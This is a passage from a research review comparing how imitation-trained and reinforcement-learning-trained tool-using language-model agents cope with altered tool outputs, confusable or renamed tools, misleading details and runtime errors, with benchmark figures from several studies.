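*Correct calls, in percent. Scores for confusable tools and misleading details leave out one of the five sources of tasks, so they are best compared down the columns.*

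Training on altered examples helped with misleading details and runtime errors. It made almost no difference with confusable tools, even though the altered examples included them. All 21 models in the study lost less than five points when the text was changed. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that reading tool output improved least, and suggests that small changes in what an agent reads matter less than changes in what it has to do.

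Much of the improvement on misleading details came from training on them directly. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a model trained on clean examples scored 18.8% on problems with misleading details. A model trained only on changed text and confusable tools scored 23.0%, and one whose training set was the same size but included misleading details scored 30.3%. Training on the other kinds of problem therefore produced a little over a third of the gain.

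The improvement with runtime errors is stronger evidence of transfer, because none of the training examples contained one. The model trained on altered examples gave up without making a second call 240 times, compared with 380 for the model trained on clean examples. Many of its additional calls were still wrong, but it succeeded in 106 more of the 1,194 attempts.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one copy by imitation and another with GRPO on simple map queries and calculations, until both did almost perfectly under the original conditions. They then changed one thing at a time. In one test, tools returned plain logs or Markdown tables instead of JSON. In another, tools had random names such as Tool_2A3D, so the model had to read the descriptions to choose the right one. In a third, a tool kept a familiar name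 but had an added description that forbade using it.

Both copies did worse under the changed conditions, to varying degrees. The copy trained by imitation tended to rely on memorised names. The copy trained with GRPO relied more on what the tools did, but had trouble recognising tasks that the available tools could not solve. Lv and colleagues attribute this trouble to the reward, which encourages the model to reach an answer. More varied syntax would not fix it, because rewarding a model only for solving tasks does not teach it when to stop.

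### When scores fall below the starting model

Most of these results show limited transfer to new harnesses rather than harm. In the studies by Bai and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, every model trained with reinforcement learning in a single harness averaged higher in new harnesses than it had before training. Training in more harnesses usually raised the average further.

Bai and colleagues report 18 benchmark scores in Claude Code for models trained with reinforcement learning in the plain harness or in OpenClaw. Three of the scores are lower than before training, falling from 6.78% to 5.79%, from 51.48% to 50.25%, and from 51.48% to 48.28%. These drops are small compared with the 22-point fall in Li and colleagues' Countdown score, and none comes from repeated training runs.

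The clearest sign of harm is in the table's runtime-error column. Reinforcement learning on clean examples lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score there from 37.1% to 32.3%, even though its score on clean tasks rose. The same happened to a smaller Qwen model, which dropped from 36.8% to 32.5%, and to a Llama model, which dropped from 34.4% to 33.2%. With only 199 underlying tasks, each drop could be chance, and the three drops are not independent because the models were tested on the same tasks.

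The fall after imitation is far too large for that. The model trained by imitation on clean examples still made a correct first call 59.8% of the time, but after an error it made a correct second call only 2.1% of the time, compared with 37.1% for the untrained model. It had apparently learned from its examples that a call always works. Reinforcement learning on similar examples did much less damage, and altering the examples raised the score above its starting level. Failed calls may therefore be the most harmful thing to leave out of an agent's training, and an evaluation that changes only the syntax would not reveal this gap.
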